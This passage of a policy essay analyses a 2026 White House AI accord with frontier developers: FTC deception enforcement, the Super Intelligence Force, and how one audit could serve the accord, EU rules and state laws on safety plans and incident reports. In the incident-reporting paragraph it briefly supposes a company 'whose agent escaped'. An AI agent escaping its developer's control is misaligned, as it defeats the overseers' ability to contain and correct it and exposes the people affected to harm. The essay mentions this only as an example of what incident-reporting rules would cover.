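The accord contains no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". A few days after signing it, he created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and deal with the companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in October that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The task force does at least ask about progress, as the December meeting shows. That is more than the White House arranged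 in 2023, when it created no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce some of the promises without a new law, because federal law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. To win a deception case, the commission generally has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. If a developer told hospitals that an independent auditor checks its controls, but had never hired one, the FTC would have a good case. The case would be much weaker if the developer had promised only "robust" controls, because experts could disagree about whether the controls were robust.

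The December dates make the accord easier to enforce, since anyone can understand what it means to hire an auditor by a given day. But they also give companies a reason to say as little as possible in public about how they comply. Mengesha found the same preference for vague triggers in safety policies.

The punishment for a first deception would usually be mild. The commission typically obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat the conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. Fines of that size mean little to a frontier developer unless the commission can count thousands of violations. The order could matter more, because it might require regular independent assessments and would make the company's voluntary promise a legal duty.

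The FTC was already investigating the industry when the companies signed. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. The accord can't have caused the inquiry, but the inquiry may have made signing more attractive to companies that wanted to look responsible. The inquiry could also give the FTC documents that show whether a company's public claims are true.

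It is doubtful that the FTC would act on them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A case against a signatory would embarrass Trump, who has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". But Ferguson could threaten a case to make the companies keep to the task force's dates, and one credible example would be enough to get everyone's attention.

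The companies also answer to people the White House doesn't control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, congressional committees and foreign governments are investigating AI developers more aggressively. State attorneys general can bring their own deception cases. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have publicly traded shares, so investors could sue if a company's false statement about its audits affected its share price.

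Congress could make the promises legally binding, but it has not done so. Around the time of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass an AI safety bill that would have made reviews mandatory, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection is enough to stop a bill that its sponsor asks the Senate to pass without a vote, so this failure doesn't show how a vote would have gone. A new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office in early January, between the accord's two deadlines. Trump could still veto a bill, but the companies have more reason to keep their promises now than when they signed, because breaking them would strengthen the case for a law. The accord says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

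### What one audit could serve

A company that keeps every promise in the accord still has to comply with the laws of the European Union and several American states. According to Crowell & Moring, state laws now require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. California has added a process for validating AI auditors. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

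These rules call for much of the same evidence, but the conclusions, recipients and deadlines differ. All of them depend on somebody finding out what a model can do and whether the company's safeguards work.

| Source of the duty | What it asks for | What a shared audit could supply | What the company must repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside check that controls operate as intended | The whole check | Reports to its own board committee |
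| EU code | A report on each model, with any independent evaluations | Test results and the evaluator's findings | The decision that risks are acceptable, regular updates, and filing with the AI Office |
| Illinois | A safety audit | Most of the technical examination, if the auditor qualifies | Any findings specific to the state's law |
| California | A published safety plan, incident reports, and a way to validate auditors | Evidence that the company follows its plan | Publication and incident reports |
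| New York | A published safety plan and incident reports | The same evidence as for California | Publication and incident reports to a different office |

The time that could be saved depends on how much of an audit is examination and how much is applying a particular authority's criteria. Suppose each outside assessment takes 100 working days, 70 to examine the company's models and controls and 30 to apply one authority's criteria. Separate assessments for the accord, the EU and Illinois would take 300 days, while a single examination with three sets of conclusions would take 160. Across six companies, that would save 840 days, which people with rare skills could spend looking for faults that the standard tests miss.

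A company can't get all of this saving just by hiring one auditor, because the authorities want different questions answered. The accord's auditor checks whether a control works as the company intended, while the test under the EU code is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor who examined only the first question would have to return for the second. A company can avoid paying twice by commissioning the broader examination and drawing the narrower conclusion from it, though this would make the accord's audits more demanding than its text requires.

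Incident reports are harder to combine because their deadlines differ. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York gives 72 hours, and the EU code's deadlines range from two to 15 days. A company whose agent escaped might file its first report in New York while it was still investigating, then send fuller versions to California and the EU. With a common form, the company could write one report for the shortest deadline and update it for all three jurisdictions.

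The accord does nothing to bring about such recognition. Its auditors need no licence, so Illinois has no particular reason to trust them, and the accord doesn't exempt signatories from any state law. California's validation process could help if other states began to accept the auditors it approves, much as small countries copied the Basel rules to reassure foreign banks. The FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing assessors nationally. The Senate draft instead sought to reduce paperwork by overriding the states' AI laws. That would save the companies effort whether or not the federal audit was as strict as the ones it replaced.
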